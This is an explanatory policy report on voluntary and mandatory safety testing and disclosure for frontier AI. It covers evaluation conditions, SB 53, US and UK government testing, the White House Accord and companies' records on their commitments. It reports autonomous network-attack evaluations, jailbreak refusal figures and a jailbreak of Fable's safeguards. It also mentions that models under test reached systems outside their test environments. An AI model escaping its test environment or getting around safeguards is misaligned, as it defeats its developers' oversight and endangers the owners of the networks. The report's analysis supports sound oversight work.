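# Voluntary and Mandatory Safety Testing and Disclosure for Frontier AI

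## What is tested, what is disclosed, and who sees it

Frontier AI safety testing checks the most capable AI models for abilities, tendencies or weaknesses that could lead to serious harm, such as skill at breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. The companies that build the models do much of this testing, and government institutes and private specialists do some too. A growing body of law governs what the companies must tell officials and the public. Policymakers argue over whether testing and disclosure should be voluntary or mandatory. The answer depends on which duty they mean, because a company can have a duty to test, to report or to be truthful without having the other two.

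A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of general ability at the time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) includes any general-purpose system that performs no more than a year behind the best. Lawmakers tend to use computing power instead because it is easier to measure. California's 2025 transparency law (*SB 53*, reproduced by the legislation tracker GovBuddy) covers models that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train (a hundred million billion billion), including later fine-tuning. Its heavier duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. EU thresholds are lower, and the EU can also designate smaller models directly, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank CSIS. Because a fixed threshold becomes outdated as models improve, California's Department of Technology must review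 the state's definitions every year.

### What an evaluation involves

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. In one called "The Last Ones", the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, gives a model initial access to a small simulated corporate network and has it attempt a 32-step attack without human help. The testers limit the model to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) and record how far it gets in each of several attempts. The Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished the whole attack in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. An earlier checkpoint (saved version) of Mythos Preview had done worse, so a model's name alone doesn't fully identify what was tested.

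The institute has since built a harder network, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every completed run, according to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026); the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, the quickest taking 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The same article reports that the testers had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a set-up error gave the model a head start. The result is still a large advance, but someone who heard only "12 out of 12" could easily conclude that any customer can now use the public version to break into a real company's network, which the test did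 not show.

Other testing choices lower a score. For its shorter hacking tasks, the AI Security Institute caps the model at 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models over time, and it accepts that the cap understates what the newest models can do.

OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber "jailbreak" evaluations, which test safeguards by trying to get a model past its restrictions, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The refusal rate gives some idea of how hard it is to get past the restrictions, while the Zero Energy figure indicates what an attacker could do once they were gone. Anyone estimating the danger from a released model needs both figures, and would also want to know how closely OpenAI's requests resemble what determined attackers try.

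### Frameworks and system cards

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which risks it tests for and what it will do if a model crosses a threshold. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "Critical" threshold for cyber capability if it can, without human intervention, find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems. It also reaches the threshold if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. OpenAI could not rule out from preliminary tests that Astra had reached this threshold, so it stepped up its testing of safeguards and security controls.

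Frameworks have become fairly similar. CSIS compared nine laws, bills, codes and pledges and found that all of them call on developers to have a framework, publish it (often with redactions), assess a model's risks and reduce them. Nearly all also call for protecting the model's weights, the numerical parameters a thief would need to copy it. SB 53 also requires large developers to describe how they use outside assessors, how they review the evidence before deciding to release a model, and how they handle risks from models that only their own staff use.

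A system card is a developer's report on one model's evaluations and safeguards, usually published at release. Readers can look there for signs that the company followed its framework, the general policy it wrote in advance. Developers may use the card to meet California's requirement to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

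Summaries leave out a good deal. Brundage and colleagues complain that public information rarely gives the precise conditions of an evaluation or lets readers tell whether the company softened or withheld bad findings. The complaint is hard to dismiss as minor after Zero Energy, where the meaning of the score depends so much on the conditions.

### Must the firm test, must it report, and must it tell the truth?

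The label "voluntary or mandatory" obscures the fact that what is tested, what is disclosed, and who sees it are separate questions. California, for example, does not require developers to hire outside evaluators, but it does require them to disclose the extent to which they used any, so a developer that used none can comply by reporting that. Illinois lawmakers made outside evaluation compulsory, as CSIS records, while New York lawmakers removed the same requirement from their bill after fierce opposition.

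SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a framework describing how it assesses dangerous capabilities, and to comply with it. The law does not list tests that every developer must run, so each company decides most of what its duty to test involves. A firm with a demanding framework therefore takes on more legal duties than a firm with a less demanding one.

Rules about truthfulness are also separate from rules requiring disclosure, since a government can punish companies for false statements about safety without requiring them to say anything. California requires publication and also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith.

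Even a strict rule against false statements doesn't ensure completeness, meaning that a company reports every relevant test, model and incident. A developer could run ten evaluations and describe only the three that went well. Everything it publishes may be accurate, but whether the report misleads depends on what it implies about the other seven. Outsiders who don't know those seven exist have no reason to ask about them.

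### Who receives the information

Public disclosure makes information available to anyone, including competitors and would-be attackers. Supervisory reporting gives information to a government body that may keep it confidential. A company can also show its evidence to a private evaluator, whose contract specifies what the evaluator may see and disclose.

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes sorting safety information by who needs it. Details of training methods and upcoming training runs would go to government alone. Risk assessments, incidents and safeguards would also go to independent experts and to other developers that contributed information of their own. A government recipient would need to be able to keep secrets, understand the material, act on it and stay impartial. Without legal powers, even an agency with excellent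 scientists could do little about a dangerous model except warn people.

An agency can learn much more than it publishes. Britain's AI Security Institute has evaluated models since November 2023, and its *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* describes the accompanying report as the institute's first public analysis of the trends, after two years of testing. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* synthesizes research into more than 30 systems, which is useful for following the field, but it does not score each one. Under California law, companies' frameworks are public, but summaries of the risks from a company's internal use of its models go to the state's Office of Emergency Services and are exempt from the state's public-records law.

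Private evaluators sometimes publish as well. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* concluded that offensive use of the model "could pose meaningful risk to real-world systems", but that it could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. If Irregular and OpenAI mean the same thing by "hardened", that finding is evidence against the Critical label that OpenAI could not rule out. Such second opinions are useful, but according to Brundage and colleagues, evaluators' contracts with developers are usually bespoke and rarely public, and developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work.

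Brundage and colleagues propose audits, in which an independent examiner checks a firm's claims and practices using non-public information. They argue that many safety details are legitimately confidential and need an expert to interpret them, so the public is better served by a trustworthy conclusion from someone who has seen the evidence than by partial evidence. But readers must then trust the auditor, whom the company may well be paying. They therefore want auditors to disclose such financial ties, and they call for research into other ways of funding auditors.

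### How the duties combine

The table compares four arrangements. The White House Accord is a set of voluntary commitments that six US companies signed in September 2026. Under the terms quoted in Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), the reports go to a committee of each company's own board. The last two rows come from banking. In a bank examination, government examiners inspect the bank's loans and controls. In a stress test, a regulator estimates how much a bank would lose in a hypothetical severe recession.

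| Arrangement | Example | Must the firm test? | Must it report? | Must what it says be true? | Who sees the results? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pledge to test and report | White House Accord | Promised, with no legal duty | Promised, to its own board | Only under general law on deception | The board and outside auditors |
| Law requiring a firm to publish and follow its own framework | California's SB 53 | As far as its framework provides | Yes, in summary | Yes, with a good-faith exception | The public; the state alone for some summaries |
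| Confidential bank examination | Routine examination of a US bank | Examiners inspect the bank | Yes, it must open its records | Yes | The supervisor and the bank |
| Compulsory public stress test | Federal Reserve's test of the largest US banks | The regulator runs the test on the bank's data | Yes | Yes | The public, bank by bank |

A mandatory system is not necessarily more public. Bank examinations are compulsory, but depositors never see the findings, while a company may voluntarily publish a long and informative system card. Mandatory systems also differ in who chooses the test. The Federal Reserve designs the scenarios for bank stress tests, but under SB 53 the developer writes the framework that the state then holds it to.

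### When a voluntary promise becomes enforceable

Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no enforcement mechanism for the Accord. Voluntary promises can be legally binding, though. For example, a used-car dealer who chooses to offer a warranty must honour it.

Contract law is the most direct way to enforce a testing commitment. If a developer agrees with a customer to have each model tested before release, and the customer pays partly on that understanding, the customer can sue if the developer skips the test. A public pledge is much harder to enforce, because usually nobody has given anything in return for it and a phrase like "robust internal controls" gives a judge little to measure conduct against. American courts sometimes enforce a promise made without an exchange if someone reasonably relied on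 it and suffered a loss as a result, but a member of the public would struggle to show that for an AI safety pledge.

The Federal Trade Commission Act forbids deceptive practices in commerce, even where there is no contract, and a claim can be deceptive even if the company was free never to make it. The commission brought many of its privacy cases against companies that broke privacy policies no general federal law had required them to post. The same reasoning could apply to a developer that told subscribers that independent experts test every model, then released one untested. It would work less well against a claim to be "responsible", which is too vague to prove false. Enforcement also depends on an agency choosing to bring the case. Duball noted that the Federal Trade Commission was not among the agencies President Trump named to deal with misuse of frontier models.

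US securities law protects investors by making it unlawful, in connection with the sale of shares, to misstate a fact that would matter to a reasonable investor or to omit one whose absence makes a statement misleading. This applies to private companies raising money as well as to listed ones. A company selling shares to the public must also issue a prospectus setting out its risks. Duball reports that Anthropic's prospectus warned of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". If a prospectus described safety tests that never took place, buyers of the shares could sue over their losses, but people harmed by the model would need a different legal claim.

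All of these laws hold a company to what it has said, so a company can reduce its legal exposure by saying less or being vaguer, and a cautious lawyer might well advise it to. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, so they can't stay silent, but they still have considerable room to choose how much to promise.

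## How voluntary government testing works in the United States and Britain

Neither US federal law nor British law requires developers to give government testers access to their models before release. Companies mostly provide access anyway, partly because testing helps them and partly because, at least in the United States, they have reason to worry about what officials might do if they refused.

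### A model's route through the American system

A developer with a new model nearing release usually goes first to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing centre in the US Commerce Department that some reports from late 2026 call CAISSI. OpenAI and Anthropic first reached agreements with the government in 2024, and these continue under updated terms, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026. By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, an announcement from its parent agency, NIST.

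Developers choose which version of a model to give CAISI, and often supply one with safeguards reduced or removed. The announcement does not require them to also supply the version customers will get, or to resubmit the model if they train it further. Checkpoints of the same model can differ in ability, as those of Mythos Preview did, so even careful testing could produce results for a weaker version than the one on sale.

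Evaluators from other agencies may take part, some of the work can happen in classified settings, and the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts from across government, regularly passes on feedback. Test results can therefore spread quite widely within the government. The announcement includes no rules on who may publish the results or how a company would leave its agreement.

A second process applies if the model is good at hacking. President Trump created it with an executive order on 2 June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark (a standard set of tests) for models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting White House and other officials, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered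 frontier models". A developer can ask for that decision while the model is still in development. If the model is covered, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days, and can work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who get the model early, partly so that they can secure critical infrastructure. Because the threshold concerns only cyber capabilities, a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would fall outside it, though CAISI could still test it under the separate agreements.

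Under the order's text, the 30 days run before release to the trusted partners, though press reports often describe them as a review before public release. Just Security, a law and policy site, points out that those partners might then keep their privileged access indefinitely. The order sets no limit on how long a company might have to wait before a public launch.

The 30-day window came out of bargaining. Citizen Digital's *Trump signs AI order giving government access to powerful models* reports that an early draft allowed up to 90 days and the companies wanted 14. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that the White House had invited technology executives to a signing in May, then dropped the plan after a few last-minute calls. The law firm Jones Walker takes the cut from 90 days as a sign that objectors saw the window as a burden on competitiveness rather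 than a safeguard. That may be true of their motives, but it doesn't show how much the cut reduced safety. A model can attempt a simulated network attack in hours, so 30 days is plenty of time to measure what it can do. Hospitals and utilities have much less time to spare if they need to fix the vulnerabilities it finds.

### The framework nobody outside can read

The order left the practical terms to a voluntary framework, due by 1 August. Companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia reviewed a draft in Washington on 4 August, and the White House did not plan to publish it, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). Forlini could not establish whether the text was final. Two days later, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) described the result of the meeting as a new voluntary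 framework and reported that smaller labs were unhappy.

There are decent reasons to keep the benchmark itself secret, since developers could train their models on published questions and a detailed list of dangerous tasks might help attackers. It's harder to see why the procedure has to be secret too. Officials could publish how long each stage lasts, who makes the decision and how a company can challenge it without revealing any test questions. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, whom Forlini quotes, objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Secrecy creates a more immediate problem for a small developer that didn't take part in the discussions, because it can't prepare for terms it hasn't seen.

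The order also lets officials decide who learns the results. They may share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so even the company whose model they tested has no stated right to its own results. The order puts nondisclosure requirements on the government's access, which protect the company's secrets but make publication less likely.

A company that refuses to take part breaks no rule. The order expressly creates no "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", and it sets no penalty for staying out. But *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), a client memo from the law firm Skadden, warns that a company outside the framework could be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts, getting early access to federal cybersecurity resources, or being chosen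 as a trusted partner for other models. For a company that sells heavily to the government, the contracts alone might be reason enough to join.

### Access in Britain

Britain's AI Security Institute also relies on developers to give it access voluntarily. Levi and colleagues describe its role in testing as more institutionalised than the American one, but they wrote before the August framework. For an outsider, the clearest difference is that the institute has published scores for named models along with the test conditions. Readers can therefore dispute the results or notice that a condition favoured the model, which they can't do with a score on the NSA's classified benchmark.

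The institute cannot block a release, and it depends on foreign companies for the models it most needs to test, since Anthropic and OpenAI are American. If one of them stopped cooperating, the institute could still test the public version as a customer, but it would lose access to models before release and probably to versions without safeguards.

### The White House Accord

In the Accord of 29 September 2026, the companies promise to check themselves and to hire someone else to check them, but none of the four commitments gives government testers any access. The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia signed, as did OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Elon Musk for xAI (the December list of companies includes SpaceX instead of xAI).

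The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes much of the text. First, each company will set up "robust internal controls" to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether a model behaves as its developer intends) during training and deployment. The controls should cover cyber, biological and chemical threats, and should stop models from breaking into systems in unintended ways. Second, an internal team will make sure the controls work and problems get fixed. Third, an independent outside auditor or evaluator will assess the same controls. Fourth, an independent committee of the company's board will receive reports from the internal team and the outside auditor or evaluator, and make sure problems get fixed.

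Recent incidents at Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI prompted the clause about unintended break-ins. All three had disclosed that models under test reached systems outside the test environment (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The six companies that signed the accord also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and the accord says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

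The commitments had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force, which the government calls the Super Intelligence Force. These details come from *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). A report carried in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) still calls the accord "nonbinding".

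| Commitment | Deadline | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Announce a roadmap by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 | What the standards must contain |
| Internal team | Form it by 31 December 2026 | How independent it is of the people building the models |
| Outside auditor | Hire one by 31 December 2026 | Who qualifies, and when the audit must finish |
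| Independent board committee | "Aim" to hold a meeting by 31 January 2027 | What happens if it doesn't meet, and how soon problems must be fixed |

A company could meet every December deadline before an auditor had examined any model. This is not a serious flaw in itself, since companies have to hire auditors before audits can begin. Duball quotes Mark Zuckerberg telling reporters that "this is a start". In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) likewise calls the framework a positive step in many ways but says it leaves questions unanswered.

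Setting a deadline for the audits would be an easy improvement. The wording of the third commitment is a deeper problem. The auditor assesses whether controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides what each control is intended to do, so a weak control would pass if it worked as designed.

The task force has sometimes used sterner language than the Accord. In October it told the labs to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). But the Accord sets no penalty, so it is unclear what would happen to a company that ignored it.

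### Why not simply require it?

One reason testing is voluntary may be that the president lacks the legal power to require it. A month before the June order, Ball and Frazier (2026), in *Kicking the Tires*, reviewed the laws a president might use to make developers submit their models. The most promising was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law for directing private industry towards defence needs. President Biden used it in 2023 to require AI testing, under an order that Trump rescinded in 2025. Ball and Frazier doubt that the act gives the president this power. One part covers priority for defence contracts, and another covers incentives to produce critical materials. A third lets the government gather information from companies, including by inspecting their books and property, but it is usually used to find weak points in supply chains. Requiring developers to hand over a frontier model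 for vetting doesn't fit neatly into any of these parts. Ball and Frazier also reject an emergency economic powers law and the Communications Act of 1934, because courts would probably not accept the readings required.

This argument is about what a president can do alone. Congress could pass a law requiring tests, and nothing in the analysis suggests that such a law would be invalid. But in September Duball described Congress as deadlocked and the president as opposed to legislation, so for the moment the realistic alternative to voluntary federal testing may have been no federal testing.

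Ball and Frazier also think companies have good reasons to agree. No lab wants to be reported as having skipped federal testing shortly before a wave of cyberattacks. They imagine a company releasing a strong hacking model days before an election, after which the losers claim that someone used it to tamper with the count. A test by CAISI two or three weeks before release would make that claim much harder to sustain. It would also give the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the federal body that helps protect civilian networks, time to warn those at risk. If CISA's director judged that a significant incident was imminent, the agency could use an existing fund to help those at risk find and fix weaknesses.

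The proposal partly answers an objection from lawyers at Jones Walker, who complain that the framework lacks "the ability to say no", which normally separates oversight from observation. Observation can still be very useful if defenders act on it. This works best for hacking, where a warning lets people patch their software before attackers strike. Two weeks' notice that a model can help design a pathogen would be much less useful, because nobody can protect a whole population that quickly.

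Voluntary agreements are also quick to make and change. CAISI brought in three more companies without waiting for a statute, and NIST stresses that the agreements leave room to respond to advances in AI. But an administration can also rewrite the terms to suit itself. The government renegotiated the earlier agreements to reflect the commerce secretary's directions and the president's AI plan.

Voluntary testing may also encourage candour. If a bad result can't block a release, a company risks less by giving testers a model without its safeguards, or by pointing them to the weakness that worries its own staff. Developers do often supply such models, which is encouraging, but this is weak evidence that compulsion would make them less open. The United States has no compulsory federal programme to compare with, and a law could require companies to supply the same versions. A legal duty would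 also cover companies that had decided to hide something, the ones a regulator would most want to reach.

Testing such complex models is difficult, but government staff at CAISI have already done 40 evaluations. This is evidence against a different defence of self-policing, offered by Trump, who told reporters that it is "very hard" for outsiders to get into the models.

Ball and Frazier end by telling the labs that a voluntary framework is the most likely way to avoid a mandatory one. So even advocates of the voluntary framework expect it to work partly because companies fear the alternative. The more companies fear that alternative, the less voluntary their participation is, and in June 2026 the alternative began to look much worse.

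### The export controls on Anthropic's models

In April, Anthropic restricted its Mythos model to selected users because of the model's hacking ability. In June it released Fable 5, a version with heavy safeguards, to the public. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order disclaiming any licensing requirement, the Commerce Department directed Anthropic to deny foreign nationals, wherever they were, access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes the directive as a secret letter issued without warning, and notes that the law is unsettled on whether a company exports anything when its model answers a foreigner's question.

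Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration who co-wrote the case for voluntary testing, described the episode four days later in Hyperdimensional's *Leviathan Waking*. By his account, officials learned of a jailbreak that got around some of Fable's safeguards and demanded that Anthropic withdraw the model. Anthropic did not, and the government imposed the controls. Anthropic could not check which of its users were American, so it had to cut off everyone. Ball admits that much of this is unclear, including how serious the jailbreak was and how clearly the officials explained their concern. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, according to AEI's *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance*. *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), from the British think tank Chatham House, called the administration's approach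 volatile.

Ball concludes that the voluntary programme had in effect become an approval regime, and that every frontier developer now needs "an explicit green light" before releasing a model. Anthropic had formally been free to go ahead, but once officials were unhappy, it didn't help that the order ruled out licensing, that the testing programme didn't exist yet, or that David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, had recently applauded OpenAI for making a model of similar ability widely available.

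This episode alone doesn't quite prove such a broad claim. The government acted after the release, in response to a particular jailbreak, and used export law instead of the June order. Anthropic was also an unusual target. It was already fighting the Department of War over being labeled a supply-chain risk, and Ball describes the company as a political enemy of the administration. The government might have phoned a rival it was on better terms with instead of using export law.

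OpenAI's case is better evidence for Ball's argument. Ball wrote in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that by 26 June GPT-5.6 appeared to be available only to a small set of US companies, at the government's request. OpenAI released the model publicly on 9 July, after what Forlini describes as close work with the government. OpenAI had no comparable feud with the administration, and this time the restriction came before general release. Google then gave the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before launch. Outsiders can't tell whether this was the voluntary programme working as designed or Google reacting to what had happened to Anthropic.

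A company could still refuse, at least in theory. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* describes the government's leverage over Anthropic as the threat of worsening an already patchy relationship. Think tanks with different politics have reached similar views of the arrangement. AEI, which is conservative, calls it "an ad hoc licensing regime". The liberal Center for American Progress also likens the government's role to licensing, and wants Congress to step in. Cato Institute (2026) commentary calls the evaluations "supposedly" voluntary and warns that officials could use approval to punish companies they dislike.

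If they are right, the argument from candour is much weaker, because a developer that expects a bad result to delay its launch has a motive to show the testers less. It would have the same motive under a licensing law. But Ball, in calling for Congress to legislate, points out that when the Food and Drug Administration rejects a drug, the company gets written reasons and can appeal. Anthropic had no such procedure.

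Ball's two positions are compatible, since someone could favour the May proposal and object to the June order without changing their mind about voluntary testing. The May proposal was for a short test run by CAISI, using publicly disclosed evaluations. The June order gave the key decision to the head of an intelligence agency, applying a classified benchmark, and set no limit on the stage that follows.

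The directive also showed how easily Britain could lose its access. A ban on foreign nationals would, on its face, cover the AI Security Institute's staff unless the letter exempted them. The institute's access therefore depends on the American government allowing it as well as on developers agreeing to provide it.

The independence of American results is also in question, because CAISI works under the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, whose department imposed the controls on Anthropic and whose letter lifted them. Even if CAISI's staff measure a model honestly, they may report the score to officials who are in a dispute with the company or seeking its favour. Ball thinks the officials who judged the Fable jailbreak had little time, little technical background and a prejudice against Anthropic. Publishing the results would at least let outsiders check whether a decision followed from the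 evidence. When both the score and the threshold are secret, a company that loses access to its market can't show that it was treated unfairly, and the government would struggle to defend even a fair decision.

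## How far companies have kept their voluntary commitments

Most of the companies that signed the White House Accord in September 2026 had made similar promises before, to President Biden's White House in 2023 and to the British and South Korean governments at a summit in Seoul in 2024. Several research and campaign groups have since scored companies on promises like these.

### The 2023 White House commitments

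Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the White House commitments in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September, and Apple in July 2024. All 16 made essentially the same eight promises. One was to carry out red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find out what harm it could do.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues split the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored every company on each. A company earned a point if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two of the researchers scored all 480 cases separately and agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

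Companies scored an average of 53% for keeping their voluntary commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple scored lowest, at 13%, though it had signed them only five months before the cut-off.

| Commitment | Average score | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Mark or trace AI-made audio and images | 92% | 14 companies got full marks |
| Report publicly on models | 64% | All 16 reported capabilities; 5 reported safety evaluations |
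| Research risks to society | 55% | Only Google and Inflection showed that their trust and safety teams had real power |
| Share information on risks | 53% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing with government |
| Red-team models | 35% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic covered every risk area listed |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 35% | No company got the point for helping citizens understand AI |
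| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% | 8 companies scored zero |
| Protect model weights | 17% or 23% | 10 or 11 companies scored zero |

The last row has two figures because the paper gives Palantir zero for weight security in the text but 100% in the table of scores. The figure is 17% if Palantir scored zero and 23% if it scored 100%. Weight security has the lowest score either way, and the overall average changes by less than one percentage point.

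Promises that don't apply to some companies affect the top and bottom of the table more. Companies that made no audio or image models got a full score for marking AI-made content, since they had nothing to mark. The eight companies that did make such models averaged 84%, still the best result for any commitment. For weight security, the same problem seems to have lowered scores instead. A company with few weights to guard could still score zero, even though Wang and colleagues say the promise made little sense for companies that largely don't develop models.

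Only seven of the 16 companies had documented any internal red-teaming. All of them described what their models could do, which also helps to market the models, but fewer than a third reported safety evaluations. But the average across all 16 companies is a poor guide to the few that build the most capable models. The six signatories that belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for frontier developers, averaged 74%, while the other ten averaged 41%.

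### Broken promises and undisclosed ones

A zero in this study means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. The company may have broken its promise, or kept it without publishing any evidence. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, and point out that only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. A company with excellent defences against theft by its own staff could score zero for weight security because it kept the details secret from potential thieves.

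The study shows that outsiders could confirm that companies kept about half their promises, but only by taking the companies' word for it. A company that published a good policy and then ignored it would have scored well, so the result doesn't show how many promises were actually kept. The researchers also gave credit for steps toward a commitment even when a company's other conduct worked against it. Meta got the point for protecting children because of its work with child-protection groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some child abuse.

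Wang and colleagues defend their method on the grounds that the commitments were public and high-profile, and that the companies had themselves spoken in favour of transparency. Their assessment seems fair as a criticism of the companies' openness. It is also a criticism of the White House, which didn't set up a way to monitor the commitments or say what would count as keeping them. Wang and colleagues suggest that signatories report after six months on what they did about each commitment.

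Outsiders can test some commitments directly, though testing the security of model weights would require trying to steal them. In February 2024, *How are voluntary commitments on vulnerability reporting* tested companies' reporting channels by sending them test reports of flaws, and also reviewed their policies. Google scored 20 out of 20, Anthropic 13, Adobe 6 and IBM 5. Ten months later, Wang and colleagues gave Anthropic full marks for its commitment on outside reports of flaws and Google only half. The two exercises measured different things, since Wang and colleagues looked for bounties and prizes, and Anthropic may have improved in between. Still, either result alone would give a misleading comparison of the two companies.

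### The Seoul commitments

Sixteen companies made more specific promises in Seoul in May 2024. Each agreed to publish a safety framework before the next international AI summit, in France in February 2025. According to Freshfields' *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, each framework would set out the thresholds at which the company considered a risk "intolerable". The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds.

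This promise included publishing by a set date, so outsiders could check that part of it directly. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, graded all 16 companies after the deadline of 10 February 2025. Six got an F, and the highest grade was Anthropic's B-. Ten had not publicly fulfilled the whole commitment. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, breaks down the group's results. Six companies had fully complied, four had partly complied and six had fallen short.

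An undated list by the AI evaluation group METR, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, fits those numbers. It shows frameworks from ten of the original 16 signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI. Inflection, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu had published none. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. The ten are therefore probably the companies that had published something by the deadline, though xAI had published only a draft. It said it would finish the framework within three months, missed that date in May 2025, and published a final version in August.

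Publishing a framework was easier than defining its risk thresholds, which the Midas Project found vague even at OpenAI and Microsoft. If a company hasn't said clearly what risk it would find intolerable, nobody can tell whether it has broken its promise to stop at that point.

### Late and missing system cards

Companies have also released models without the safety documents that usually accompany them. Three cases from 2025 came with quite different explanations.

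Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and published its system card, which Google calls a model card, about three weeks later. Tulsee Doshi, who led the Gemini product team, told TechCrunch that Google considered the release experimental and had already tested the model for safety. But Google opened the model to free users within days, so many people were using it before they could read anything about those tests.

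OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to developers on 14 April 2025 without a system card. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that it wouldn't get one because it wasn't a frontier model. The White House commitments that OpenAI signed in July 2023 covered models more powerful than the "current" industry frontier, and gave GPT-4 as an example of that frontier. Whether the release was consistent with those commitments depends on whether "current" refers to July 2023 or to the date of a model's release. GPT-4.1 was well ahead of the GPT-4 of July 2023, but not of the best models available in April 2025.

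xAI launched Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 and published its model card on 20 August. In the meantime Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to the company, said that xAI had evaluated the model for dangerous capabilities. If so, the company had results and spent six weeks not publishing them.

These cases show how easily a company can postpone disclosure when it decides for itself which releases its commitments cover, though none shows that a company skipped its tests. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a report by the time they deploy a new frontier model, so a similar delay could now break the law.

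### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It set out capability levels and the safeguards each would require. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the policy's central commitment to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's safety procedures couldn't keep up. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with a third version that omitted this promise.

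Anthropic argued that pausing alone could make the world less safe. If one developer stopped while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", according to the statement quoted by Shapero (2026) in *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*. Anthropic also said that the industry had not reached the consensus on risks that it had hoped for. An executive told Time magazine that unilateral commitments didn't make sense if competitors were "blazing ahead", a remark repeated in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

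Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaces the old trigger with a safety roadmap, regular risk reports that receive some external review, and an appendix of commitments related to what competitors do. Anthropic had revised the policy three more times by the end of May.

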